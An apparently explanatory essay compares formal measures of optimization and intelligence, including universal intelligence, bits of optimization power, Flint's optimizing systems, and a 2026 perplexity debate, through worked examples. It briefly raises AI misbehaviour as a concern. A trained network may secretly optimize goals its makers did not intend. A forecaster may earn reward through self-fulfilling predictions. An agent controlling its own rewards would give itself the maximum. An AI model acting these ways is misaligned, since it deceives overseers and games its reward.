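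Hernández-Orallo objects that one can make any environment bounded by dividing the reward in cycle i by 2^i, and that the discount is then merely "hardwired in the environment". The playground slide is an example, since its rewards are exactly those of a slide that gives 1/16 for resting and 1 for sliding, with a discount factor of 1/2. The environment's designer therefore chose an effective horizon of two cycles. If the ladder had four rungs, resting forever would still yield a total of 1/16 while climbing would yield only 1/31, so the short-sighted agent would be playing optimally. If rewards shrank by a tenth per cycle instead of a half, climbing the same four rungs would be optimal again, and Υ includes both versions.

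So with a bounded sum, the environments set the horizon, and their weights determine how much each horizon counts. For every N, there is an environment that gives a single reward of 1 for the right first action, but only in cycle N. The weights of these environments can't add up to more than 1, so they must shrink towards zero as the delay grows. How fast they shrink depends on the reference machine. Hernández-Orallo concludes much the same, that bounding the rewards is basically the same as choosing a discount from outside, with a universal distribution over programs that generate discounts.

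This is still better than choosing one γ, because no single horizon applies to every task. An environment can delay nearly all its reward until cycle 1,000,000, and an agent that can't wait that long will miss it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes Υ as in effect covering all computable distributions of reward over time.

Hernández-Orallo's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that in the great majority of bounded environments the first actions matter vastly more than the rest, even though the agent is still exploring when it takes them. The planner on the slide earns three quarters of its total reward in the first two cycles and 99.9% in the first ten. An agent that rests for ten cycles and then discovers climbing earns a total of 0.0628, hardly more than the 0.0625 it would earn if it never discovered climbing. *Measuring universal intelligence*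 (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives a similar example, in which a robot earns a reward for pressing the button that matches the position of a ball. The first press is worth 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on, so the first press accounts for half of the total reward available.

Legg and Hutter would not regard all of this as a defect. They argue that whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult depends on the time scale. Solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, while solving it in the very long run may only require trying a vast number of solutions. They see intelligence as the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows, so a measure should reward speed. That justifies some emphasis on early cycles, but it doesn't explain why an agent that spends ten cycles learning should lose nearly all of its score on the slide.

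In practice, researchers still tend to set the horizon explicitly. Legg and Veness couldn't use the bounded sum in their AIQ test because there is no way to know whether a randomly drawn program will respect the bound. They considered geometric discounting, but it gives the least weight to the late cycles, when an agent has probably learned the most. They settled on undiscounted rewards over episodes of fixed length. When they tried discounting, the results resembled those from shorter episodes. Theoretical work also still relies on a discount chosen by the researcher. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results beyond geometric discounting only to discount sequences that shrink faster than a geometric one, which keeps the effective horizon bounded.

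### Whose preferences count

The bits in the table above are based on ranking outcomes by total reward, but Yudkowsky's definition in *Measuring Optimization Power* uses the agent's own preference ordering, which is arguably different for a short-sighted agent. Suppose the agent ranks episodes by their first reward and uses each later reward in turn only to break ties, the way a dictionary orders words. This ordering reproduces every choice the agent makes on the slide. Resting four times is now the best four-cycle episode, and a random agent does it with probability 1/16, so the rester scores 4 bits, the maximum. The planner's episode is the worst because it begins with a reward of 0, so the planner scores 0 bits.

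The agent therefore does worse than chance but performs perfectly by its own ordering. This is reasonable if optimization means getting what one wants, since impatience is a preference and not a mistake. But an observer has to infer that preference, and the agent's behavior on the slide is poor evidence for it. Yudkowsky remarks that if a coin always lands heads, there is no need to say it wants to, because describing what it does is enough. "It always rests" is likewise a shorter description than any account of the agent's desires. To show that the agent pursues the next reward, one would have to change the environment, for example by raising the immediate reward for climbing, and see whether it starts to climb or keeps resting, as the do-nothing policy would.

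Υ doesn't need to infer the agent's preferences because the environment supplies the reward. The short-sighted agent gets 1/16 on the slide whatever it prefers, and this lowers its score just as incompetence would. Its impatience helps in other environments. For example, if resting in the first cycle earns 1/32 and nothing earns a reward after that, the short-sighted agent gets the maximum, while the planner gets nothing because it starts by climbing.

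Legg and Hutter concede that putting the reward in the environment is somewhat artificial. The universe has no notion of reward for particular agents, and humans interpret events as good or bad internally, as when touching something hot causes pain. But if an agent had complete control over its rewards, the perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent, but they fold this system into the environment for simplicity. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function. That function could include a strong preference for early reward, which would score the short-sighted agent by something close to its own standard, but someone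 other than the agent would still have to choose the function.

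## A predictor that does not act on the world

In some environments, being short-sighted does not reduce a player's reward. In the Two Coins Game, a guess affects only the reward for that round, not how the coins land or whether the player sees them. A short-sighted player who knows the odds therefore does as well as one who plans a thousand rounds ahead.

The game is a passive environment, meaning that the agent's actions don't affect what it observes. The weather is passive for a forecaster, and so is a printed book for someone guessing the next letter. In an active environment, the agent's actions can change what it observes next.

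Prediction fits into Legg and Hutter's framework as a special case of acting. The action is the guess, the observation is what then happens, and the reward depends on whether the two match.

Not every passive environment is a prediction task, though. On the playground slide, the agent gets the same blank observation in every cycle, so its actions don't affect its observations either. But climbing now changes the reward in the next cycle, whereas in a prediction task each reward depends only on the latest guess and the observation that follows it. The observation also has to be informative. If the coins landed out of sight and the player learned only whether the guess had won, the player would have to try different guesses to find out how the coins were biased. Looking only one round ahead could then reduce the player's total reward again.

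### Tests for spectators

Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of predicting sequences. It weights and updates its hypotheses as AIXI does, but it has no actions to choose. Leaving some technicalities aside, Legg and Hutter pair each ideal system with a test:

| Environment | Ideal system | Test or measure |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Solomonoff induction | C-Test |
| Active | AIXI | Universal intelligence, Υ |

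Hernández-Orallo developed the C-Test, in which the test-taker gives the next or missing letter in a series. In the series a, d, g, j, each letter comes three places after the one before, so the next letter is m. This item has a complexity of 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between a series that goes backwards through the alphabet and one that goes forwards two letters at a time, so the next letter is g.

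These complexities are values of Levin's Kt, which is computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity. In every item, one explanation is much simpler than all the others that fit, so the answer is unambiguous and the test is less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. Υ lacks this advantage because it includes every computable environment, not just a selection of clear ones. By the time Legg and Hutter wrote, people had taken the C-Test with plausible results. Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had led to a usable test.

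They mainly criticize the C-Test for being static and passive. It sets one-off problems, so it doesn't directly measure how someone learns over time, and the answers have no effect on what comes next. They make the same complaint about a proposal by W. D. Smith, in which an algorithm generates problems and scores the answers. They write that success in the real world requires one to be "more than an insightful spectator".

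Prediction tests such as the C-Test do leave a lot out. Someone taking the C-Test never has to give up a reward now for a larger one later, or try something to see what happens. A system could answer every item correctly and still stay at the bottom of the slide forever. But prediction is still an important part of intelligence. AIXI also has to choose actions, but its predictions contain all its information about its environment.

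### The universal intelligence of a predictor

Suppose a system predicts the next observation, outputs that prediction as its action, and does nothing else. It does well in environments that reward correct predictions. If a correct guess in cycle k earns 2^(−k), a system that gets the first twenty binary guesses right has earned all but about a millionth of the total reward. A system that guesses at random earns half on average. Υ includes one such environment for every computable sequence, and the simplest sequences have the most weight.

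In other environments, the system's reward depends on how someone has connected its predictions to the available actions. On the slide, the observation is always blank, so the system always makes the same prediction and takes the same action. It earns 1/16 if that action is "rest" and 1/3 if it is "climb". Always climbing earns the most any policy can get, because an agent at the top slides down whatever it does. In the environment that rewards changing one's action, the observations are also blank, and the predictor earns nothing under either connection. Its predictions are correct in all these cases, but its rewards range from the minimum to the maximum.

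Some environments punish correct predictions. A pure predictor ignores its rewards, so it would keep predicting correctly even when punished for it. On a symmetric reference machine its Υ is therefore 0, like that of any agent that ignores rewards. To score above 0, it would have to notice whether correct predictions are rewarded or punished and choose its answers accordingly, but it would then be pursuing reward and no longer be a pure predictor.

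### Compression and perplexity

A good predictor can also compress text. If it gives the next character a probability p, an ideal code needs about −log₂ p bits to record that character. A character with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with 1/1,024 takes ten. The formula resembles the one for optimization power, but a good predictor needs few bits because it usually gives high probabilities to the characters that occur.

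Legg and Hutter discuss Mahoney's proposal to replace the Turing test with a test of text compression. At the time, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people needed about 1 because they could use their knowledge of the world and follow the argument. A program that compressed dialogue extremely well would have to predict which replies are likely at each point. This would enable it to pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in a typed conversation. The Hutter Prize used a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia, on the theory that compressing it very well requires a good model of the world as well as of English.

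Legg and Hutter mention two doubts about compression tests. First, it isn't clear that a powerful compressor could easily be turned into a general-purpose AI. Second, a young child knows a lot about interacting with the world, but this knowledge would hardly help to compress an encyclopedia written for adults. So the child might do badly on the test while doing well in many active environments.

A similar disagreement arose in late 2026 over perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits the model needs per token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that training a predictor on a very large body of text produces the intelligence that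 other methods mostly harness. Pachocki wants AI companies to compare their models by perplexity and use it to set common limits on development. OpenAI then endorsed perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that perplexity is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much this matters for downloadable reasoning models. Among those with equal perplexity, capability scores rose over time about half as fast as the scores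 of the best downloadable reasoning models overall. Perplexity can also underrate a capable model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it gives some of the text a probability of zero. They also note that Pachocki had already named progress outside the prediction stage as a challenge for the proposal. The two companies therefore seem to agree on what perplexity leaves out and to disagree mainly about how much should depend on it.

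### What counts as the outcome

A predictor's optimization power depends on what counts as its outcome. Suppose a system predicts whether each of the next twenty days will be dry or wet, and gets all twenty right. If the outcome is the list of guesses, ranked by how many are correct, and the baseline is a coin flip for each day, only one of the 1,048,576 possible lists does as well, so the system scores 20 bits. With 18 correct guesses it would score 12.3 bits, since 211 of the possible lists are at least that good.

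The score differs from the predictor's value in a prediction environment. A predictor that misses one day out of twenty scores 15.6 bits, whichever day it misses. But if a correct guess in cycle k earns a reward of 2^(−k), missing the first day reduces the total reward by half, while missing the last reduces it by about a millionth.

Now take the weather itself as the outcome, with more dry days ranking higher, and suppose nobody reads the guesses. For simplicity, let each day be dry with a probability of 1/2, independently of the others. If 16 of the twenty days are dry, the system scores 7.4 bits. If only four are dry, it scores 0.002 bits. A broken system that got every day wrong would score exactly the same, because neither system has any effect on the weather. Over many trials, both would average what an idle system does. (Strictly speaking, the guesses are part of the world too, as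 ink on paper or charges in a computer's memory, so this calculation has to leave them out.)

The guesses can affect the world if someone acts on them. Suppose a farmer must choose in advance which of the twenty days to harvest on, and succeeds if that day is dry. Without a forecast, the farmer succeeds half the time. With a perfect forecast, the farmer succeeds whenever at least one day is dry, and a dry harvest scores 1 bit. By Yudkowsky's reasoning about optimization processes, this bit belongs to the forecaster and the farmer together.

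| Outcome | Baseline | Score after twenty correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| The list of guesses | A coin flip for each day | 20 bits |
| The weather, with the guesses unread | The weather without the system | The same as an idle system's |
| A dry harvest | A farmer without a forecast | 1 bit |

The system makes the same guesses in every row, so its optimization power is undefined until someone specifies the outcome. Knowing that it predicted perfectly isn't enough to determine which outcome to use.

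Yudkowsky's rule for attributing preferences favours scoring the list of guesses. "It tries to guess correctly" is a short statement that helps to predict what the system will output for any new sequence, whereas "it wants dry weather" doesn't help to predict anything the system does. But someone who wants to know how much the system changes the world would still need one of the other two scores, since 20 bits would be a very misleading answer.

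A predictor can also affect its environment through the people who read its predictions. A farmer who reads a weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but depositors who read that their bank will fail may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A system rewarded for correct forecasts could therefore earn rewards by predicting failures that its own predictions cause.

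## Water running downhill and other processes without an agent

Unlike a predictor, a river makes no guesses that we can check, but a formula that uses only results can still give it a high score. Suppose a valley has 1,024 equal patches, ranked from highest to lowest, and rain that falls on any of them ends up in the lowest. If the baseline is that the water is equally likely to be in any patch, the river scores 10 bits. If the baseline is what happens by default, it scores 0, because water runs downhill anyway.

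In a 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky in the comments under *Optimization*, Shane Legg objected to scores like the 10 bits. Legg had a measure of his own, universal intelligence, which he and Hutter had set out a year earlier.

### A tiny target on a slope

Legg argued that the size of a target relative to the space around it isn't enough to measure an optimizer's power. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space is smooth and slopes towards the target, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or its slopes are deceptive.

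A commenter called Andy compared this to two positions given in different coordinate systems. Andy argued that some transformation should turn the hard space into an easy one, so that the targets could be compared fairly. Legg agreed that such transformations exist. For example, one can list all the points in order of desirability and pick the first. But whoever makes that list has essentially solved the problem already, so picking the first point no longer tests the optimizer.

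Another commenter suggested that the transformation amounts to replacing the simple count with a different measure on the hard space. One could then calculate the information gained as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Legg's point still applies, because if the optimizer is certain to reach the single best outcome, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that outcome's baseline probability, which is again the optimization power.

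Yudkowsky first answered that some problems look easy because their solutions are among the first people would try. People searching for their keys start with the likeliest places, which is like giving those places more weight in the baseline. How easy a problem looks therefore depends on the searcher. Following a slope to its lowest point seems easy now but might have seemed much harder to Archimedes. Yudkowsky allowed that one could replace the uniform baseline, but added that anyone who does so is bringing their own intelligence into the problem.

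That is close to what Legg had told Andy. Yudkowsky and Legg agreed that reshaping the space does part of the optimizer's work, but Yudkowsky kept the plain count, while Legg thought it didn't measure power. Legg said the only way to deny this was to believe strongly in the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all search methods do equally well when averaged over all problems. In that average, helpful slopes and deceptive ones cancel out, but the problems people want to solve usually have more structure.

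Yudkowsky then distinguished the difficulty of a problem, the optimization power exerted in solving it, and the intelligence used. Phil Goetz, another commenter, replied with the problem of finding the vector x that maximizes the negative of its length, which he meant to be easy on all three counts.

Suppose the vector has d coordinates, each a whole number from −499 to 500. The best vector consists entirely of zeros, and it is one of 1,000^d possibilities, so finding it scores

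d × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10d bits

With 100 coordinates, the score is 997 bits. A one-line program can get this score by writing 100 zeros. A program that isn't given the answer can start from any vector, nudge one coordinate at a time and keep every change that shortens the vector. Each added coordinate requires at most 500 more successful nudges but multiplies the number of possible vectors by 1,000.

By comparison, opening a lock that has a 20-digit code and gives no hint until the whole code is right scores 66 bits. This is less than the 70 bits for a vector with seven coordinates, so the correct code takes up a larger share of its space than the vector target does. Yet a machine that tried a billion codes per second would need about 1,600 years on average to open the lock.

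In his last comment in the exchange, Legg argued that since Yudkowsky had proposed the measure to quantify the power of "a mind or mindlike process", anything with a very high score should be a powerful mind. But a simple algorithm on modest hardware, which clearly isn't a powerful mind, can get a massive score on problems like Goetz's.

### Separating power from intelligence

The distinction between power and intelligence is coherent, but it doesn't solve the problem raised by the vector program. The program scores 997 bits with almost no time or memory, so dividing its power by the resources it uses, as Yudkowsky does to measure intelligence, makes it look more impressive.

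Yudkowsky's essay also mentions measuring intelligence by how much prior thinking one would need to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. This works better here. Writing zeros takes hardly any thought, so the vector program would score low. But this measure isn't a count of outcomes, and it is much harder to calculate.

The argument resumed a month later under *Measuring Optimization Power*. A commenter called Toby described two tasks, each with an output of 10 million bits. In the first, neighbouring bits must match, so the only solutions are all zeros and all ones, and the score is 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must play as a pleasant song when read as a music file. Far more outputs qualify, so the score is lower, but the task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people see the short program that solves it. The first task would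 be harder for someone who could only try random outputs and learn whether each one passed.

This is true of blind search, and it shows that the bits measure how long a random search would take. It doesn't answer Legg's question about the power of systems that search better than chance.

In the same thread, a commenter called David proposed fixing this by averaging performance over a large class of landscapes. A program that always climbs uphill does as well on a single hill as one that can find the highest peak in a mountain range, but the second has the higher average. Someone suggested in reply doing this in general, with Solomonoff's weighting of possibilities by simplicity and a simple reference machine, which is close to Υ. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky summarizes intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also requires more than one kind of task and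 so excludes a program that can only write zeros.

### The same end from many starting points

Yudkowsky's other condition is that an optimization process should reach the same goal from different starting points. This excludes lucky accidents, but the vector program still meets the condition because it nudges its coordinates to zero from any starting point. The river also meets it, because rain can fall on any of the 1,024 patches and still reach the lowest one.

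The condition also conflicts with the formula. In *[SEQ RERUN] Optimization*, a 2012 discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one participant pointed out that counting states makes an oil refinery a more powerful optimizer than most people, because it puts so much matter in order. Another thought the measure should be how much a refinery's inputs could vary while it still made good products. By that standard, a perfect refinery would turn landfill waste into valuable goods. The first participant replied that the count includes only what the refinery does handle, not what it could.

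Another example in the same discussion is a sorting program. Given ten different numbers, it produces one of 3,628,800 possible orders and scores 21.8 bits. Given ten identical numbers, it scores 0, because every order is equally good. The program's code and its ability to sort are the same in both cases.

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, makes this ability to cope with different conditions part of the definition of an optimizing system. Such a system tends to evolve towards a small set of configurations, the target set, from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction. It must also keep moving towards the target set if something disturbs it on the way.

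One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting a guess x so as to reduce (x² − 2)². With a step size of 0.05, a first guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, on the way to 1.414. If someone overwrites 1.393 with 1.8 while the program is running, the next guess is 1.354 and the program recovers. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. (The basin has limits, though. A first guess of −1 leads to −1.414, and a first guess of 0 never moves.)

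| System | What happens after a disturbance | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | It still rolls to the bottom | Yes, weakly |
| Ball in a valley with a robot that wants it at the bottom | The robot can lift it over new obstacles | Yes, more strongly |
| Tree | It regrows, even from a stump | Yes |
| Moving billiard balls | They come to rest somewhere else | No |
| Satellite in orbit | It stays in its new orbit | No |
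| Water in a bottle with a lid | Spilled water doesn't return | No |

On this definition a river is a weak optimizing system, like the ball. It can flow around a boulder, but a dam higher than the surrounding ground can hold it back permanently. A robot carrying the water in buckets could get past the dam, but changing a few bits in its memory could make it stop working or carry the water uphill. Flint uses the term "retargetability" for the possibility of changing a system's target with a tiny alteration, which a ball in a valley lacks. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* formally defines robustness and retargetability for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules.

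Flint doesn't divide a system into an optimizer and the thing it optimizes. For example, no particular part of a tree makes it grow. This avoids having to find the agent before removing it from the baseline, but the definition then applies to the whole valley rather than to the water alone.

A reader of Flint's essay gives an example similar to Goetz's, in which someone adds any number of dummy variables to a system, all of which reset to zero at every step. This makes the basin arbitrarily large while the target set stays the same size, so the system looks like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer. Dividing the size of the basin by the size of the target set would therefore repeat the fault that Legg found. Flint's idea avoids this fault only if robustness depends on which kinds of disturbance a system survives, and someone has to decide which kinds matter.

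Another reader points out that the definition misses a program that finds the minimum of a function by setting its slope to zero and solving the equation. The program never moves gradually towards the answer, so it has essentially no basin, but most people would say that it optimizes.

### When talk of goals adds nothing

Yudkowsky's remark about the coin that always lands heads suggests another way to exclude the river. Talk of goals is useful when we can't predict a system's steps in detail but can predict a narrow result, and when no simpler description predicts that result. Nobody can predict a raindrop's route around every stone, though anyone can predict that it will end up low down. But "water runs downhill" already predicts this, so saying that the water wants to be low adds nothing.

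The test also rules out the one-line vector program, since "it writes zeros" is a complete description of it. The test gives a less clear result for the program that nudges its coordinates, because that program's route depends on where it starts and on who interferes with it.

In the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader raises the harder question of where between flowing water and firing neurons a process stops being simple and deterministic. Another asks whether the principle of least action is infinitely intelligent. Under this principle, the planets follow a path that usually minimizes a quantity called the action, and that reader can never think of a better path. If a baseline spreads its probability evenly over a continuous range of paths, the best one has probability zero and therefore an infinite score.

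Yudkowsky doesn't exclude systems for being deterministic, and considers a program that provably plays perfect checkers the most powerful optimizer possible for that game. The test concerns what an observer finds useful, and Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to describe humans in terms of goals, because it could model their brains like the moving parts of a machine.

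A participant in the 2012 discussion takes this further, arguing that "it follows the laws of physics" is a very short description of anything, so goals should never be worth mentioning. The reply was that the laws predict little without the current state, and describing every particle in a brain takes an enormously long message. This seems right for observers like us, but it also means that whether something counts as an optimizer can change with the observer's knowledge, even when the system stays the same.

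### Good results without an optimizer

Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), wants a definition of an optimiser that one could check by examining the system. The practical worry is that a trained neural network might do its own optimization without its makers knowing, and steer towards something they didn't intend. The makers would like to find this out before they run the network.

Filan criticizes definitions that say a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. Yudkowsky's measure is one of the examples. If an open bottle of water has a 1 in 1,024 chance of still being full after a year, a lid that keeps the water in scores 10 bits. But the lid is only a rigid object made by someone who wanted the water to stay in the bottle.

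Filan concedes that Yudkowsky can exclude the lid, as with the coin, because its shape and rigidity describe it more simply than a goal would. The second example is Filan's own liver, which is complicated. Without it, Filan would be dead and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make Filan's bank balance much higher. It would still be wrong to say the liver is optimizing the balance.

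One commenter replied that optimizers produced both objects, so the definition might describe things "downstream" of an optimizer. Filan answered that the Earth's crust would then be downstream of an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be far fewer Holiday Inns without the crust. Another commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms. Robustness again distinguishes this cap well from an ordinary one, because it would stay on the bottle against determined opponents, while an ordinary cap stays on only in a narrow range of circumstances.

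A later essay, *Optimisation*, distinguishes two reasons a thing may be good at achieving an outcome. Predictions may guide its behaviour, or some process may have selected it for achieving that outcome. The liver fits the second description, since evolution selected livers for keeping animals alive. A river fits neither, since no predictions guide it and nothing selected it for reaching the sea.

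Comparing outcomes with and without a system can also miss real optimization. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing the board game Go well and trying to win. The champion Shin Jinseo stands unnoticed behind Filan, ready to take over if Filan disappears or starts playing badly. Removing Filan would therefore make a win more likely, even though Filan is trying to win. If Shin would win 99% of the time, a win by Filan scores only 0.01 bits. Against a baseline of random moves, with no Shin to step in, the same win would score much higher.

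Filan would prefer a definition based on a system's internal workings. Gradient ascent, for example, is recognizably an optimization algorithm because each step improves its objective a little. In a later review, Filan still endorsed the argument but knew of no satisfactory definition of this kind. Υ doesn't qualify, because it depends only on the policy.

### Orderings and utilities

Alex Altair, who has worked on a general theory of optimization, accepts that a ball rolling into a basin optimizes. Altair says optimization happens whenever a system's state moves up an ordering over time, and measures it as the later state's score in bits minus the earlier state's. If rain falls on a patch of land in the middle of the ranking, which scores 1 bit, and ends up in the lowest patch, which scores 10, the river has gained 9 bits.

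Agents are a special kind of optimizer on this view, because they also have utilities. Suppose there are five states, A to E, ordered from worst to best. One action has a 30% chance of leading to B and a 70% chance of leading to D. Another has a 40% chance of leading to A and a 60% chance of leading to E. The ordering alone doesn't determine which action is better. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both actions have an expected utility of 2.4. Raising the value of E to 5 makes the second action better, and lowering it to 3.5 makes the first one better.

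Water running downhill does not choose its path. Gradient descent follows the slope, and in natural selection, random mutations arise and some die out. Altair sees no need for utilities in gradient descent or natural selection. One critic suggested that utilities could still have a use. For example, if a ball gets stuck in one hole twice as often as in another, those frequencies might serve as weights. But the critic conceded that deriving a utility function from a system's typical behaviour and then using it to score that behaviour would be rather circular.

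*Optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail with the same title as Yudkowsky's essay, similarly distinguishes agents from processes like a ball rolling into a valley. Agents seem especially dangerous because they are "trying" to bring about changes, and the ball isn't.

Altair's distinction narrows the earlier complaint that optimization power uses only the order of outcomes. This is a defect in a score for an investor or a planner, who has to weigh risks, but a river has nothing beyond an ordering for a score to use.

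### Giving a river a policy

To score a river with Υ, someone must first decide what counts as part of the river, what it observes and what its actions are. Suppose the boundary encloses the water and its bed, the observations are flashes of light, and the action is the place where the water leaves the valley. The water leaves at the same place whatever the lights do, so the river scores like the do-nothing policy.

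We could instead draw the boundary around the water alone. Its observations are the heights of the neighbouring patches, and its action is to move to the lowest. This policy responds to what it observes and earns the maximum reward in a smooth valley that rewards low ground. But its actions don't depend on its rewards, so it again scores 0 on a symmetric reference machine.

A more cleverly drawn boundary could make the river look very intelligent. Someone could feed each observation to a chess program and open a sluice gate that sends the water into the channel for the chosen move. If the boundary includes the program, the policy plays good chess, but the water contributes nothing to that. Legg's reply to Andy, that whoever designed the translation has already solved the problem, also applies here.

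Once the boundary is settled, Υ avoids Legg's objection to counting. The value of finding the zero vector is at most 1 for any number of coordinates. Going from 10 coordinates to 100 adds almost 900 bits of optimization power but doesn't change this value. A program gets credit in every environment where its behavior helps, whether it follows slopes or only writes zeros.

The drawback is that Υ is of little use for measuring the processes Yudkowsky most wanted to include. He uses the term "optimization processes" partly to cover natural selection, which produced the butterfly before any human engineer could. An outcome-based measure can score the butterfly without anyone deciding what evolution observes or how it acts. It can also score a machine that destroys the solar system, whether or not anyone considers the machine intelligent, and Yudkowsky argues that the outcome is what matters when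 judging the danger.

The outcome-based score still needs an ordering of outcomes, and some natural processes don't have one. One variant of a gene can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. No ranking of the variants fits this cycle, so the number of bits is undefined, and Yudkowsky doesn't count the process as optimization.

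## A lucky winner and a chess computer

A lottery player's preference ordering ranks winning above losing. If a ticket has a one-in-a-million chance, a win scores log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* gives this figure for any one-in-a-million solution. The winner needed no skill to get this score, and someone who bribed the operator to draw the right number would score the same. Yudkowsky's safeguard against choosing the ordering afterwards doesn't help here, because even before the draw the player wanted to win.

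Changing the baseline doesn't help either. The score of 19.9 bits is calculated against a baseline of holding a random ticket. If the baseline is buying no ticket, a win has probability zero, so its score is infinite. If a million people hold different numbers, one of them is certain to win, so anyone who looks for a 19.9-bit result after the draw will find one.

Winning the lottery doesn't raise a player's score on a measure based on expected reward. If a $1 ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning $500,000, buying it loses 50 cents on average. Not buying is the better policy, whatever the result of the draw.

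### The game of twenty notes

Legg and Hutter use another game to argue that a measure of intelligence should not simply reward success. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks the player to say yes or no. The questioner hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no, then moves on to the next. An intelligent player might try both answers a few times, but would have settled on yes by round 13. The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in that round. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no in round 13 and survive.

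To score this in bits, suppose the ordering ranks survival above death and ignores money, and the baseline is a player who answers at random. Someone who always says yes dies and scores 0 bits. Someone who always says no survives with no money and scores 1 bit, because half of all random players also survive.

Legg and Hutter think "yes" was the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew, and that the survivor benefited from "dumb luck". Experience is often too limited to determine what to do, so an agent has to rely on good assumptions, such as Occam's razor. They want a measure that rewards using such assumptions on average, even if doing so sometimes leads to failure.

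Taking the expected reward within this one game wouldn't achieve that, because nothing in the game is random. The questioner always shoots in round 13, so a player who always says yes dies every time. The sensible player does better only once other environments count too. Suppose a game pays 1/40 for each note and 1/2 for being alive at the end:

| Game | Always says yes | Always says no |
|---|---|---|
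| No gun | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gun in round 13 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A program for the second game has to specify the round and the shooting. If that takes 10 extra bits, the game with the gun has 1/1,024 of the weight of the ordinary one, and saying yes is a much better policy overall. Saying no would be better only if the game with the gun had more than 2.5 times the weight of the ordinary game, which an odd reference machine could give it.

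### Averaging the bits

Averaging can handle the lottery case, where the luck comes from chance. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* averages bits over the possible outcomes of an action, and a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes doing the same for a whole system, calling the score from one occasion the "optimization pressure exerted" and keeping "optimization power" for the average. A random lottery ticket then has an optimization power of 0.00002 bits, while the player who bribes the operator still has 19.9 bits.

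The average depends on probabilities that an observer may not know. In the commenter's example, a machine works on a puzzle with eight equally likely states and always leaves it in either the best state, which scores 3 bits, or the second best, which scores 2. Three runs score 2, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2.33. But if the machine reaches the best state 9,999 times in 10,000, its true average is almost 3 bits and the observer saw an unlucky sample. An observer needs far more data when successes are rare. Someone who wins the lottery once in 1,000 draws has an observed average of 0.02 bits, about a thousand times too high.

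Some systems can't repeat an episode. The commenter imagines having exerted a trillion bits of optimization over a lifetime, although reruns of that life with small, seemingly irrelevant changes would average only a million. Nobody can carry out those reruns, so estimating the average means working out what the person would have done in circumstances that never arose, which is what a policy describes.

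Averaging also fails to remove luck that lasts. Another commenter imagines that someone tells the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now get far more of what he wants than Einstein can, and he could do so again in every rerun that starts after he learns the password. Yet nobody would call him more intelligent than Einstein. Under Υ, the password helps him only in the few environments that contain the account.

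### What a surprising result is evidence for

Yudkowsky also uses bits as evidence that an optimizer was at work. The reader who objected that a 10-bit result can count against an optimizer compared this to a fallacy about p-values. A p-value is the probability, if there is no real effect, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Optimization power likewise starts from a "tail" probability, which covers the actual outcome and everything better. To update on evidence, one needs the probability of the actual result under each hypothesis:

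odds of an optimizer afterwards = odds before × P(result, given an optimizer) / P(result, given no optimizer)

Suppose outcomes vary continuously and a result scores between 10 and 11 bits. Without an optimizer, the probability of a score in that range is 1/1,024 − 1/2,048, or 1/2,048. The other probability depends on what optimizers usually achieve:

| What optimizers achieve | Chance of 10 to 11 bits with an optimizer | Effect on the odds of an optimizer |
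|---|---|---|
| Always at least 100 bits | 0 | Multiplied by 0 |
| Anything from 0 to 100 bits, equally likely | 1/100 | Multiplied by about 20 |
| Always 10 to 11 bits | 1 | Multiplied by 2,048 |

The tail probability is about one in a thousand in every row, so we can't use it to tell these cases apart. The reader grants that the inference works if an optimizer is equally likely to exert any number of bits. In the middle row, each additional bit doubles the odds, up to the limit of 100.

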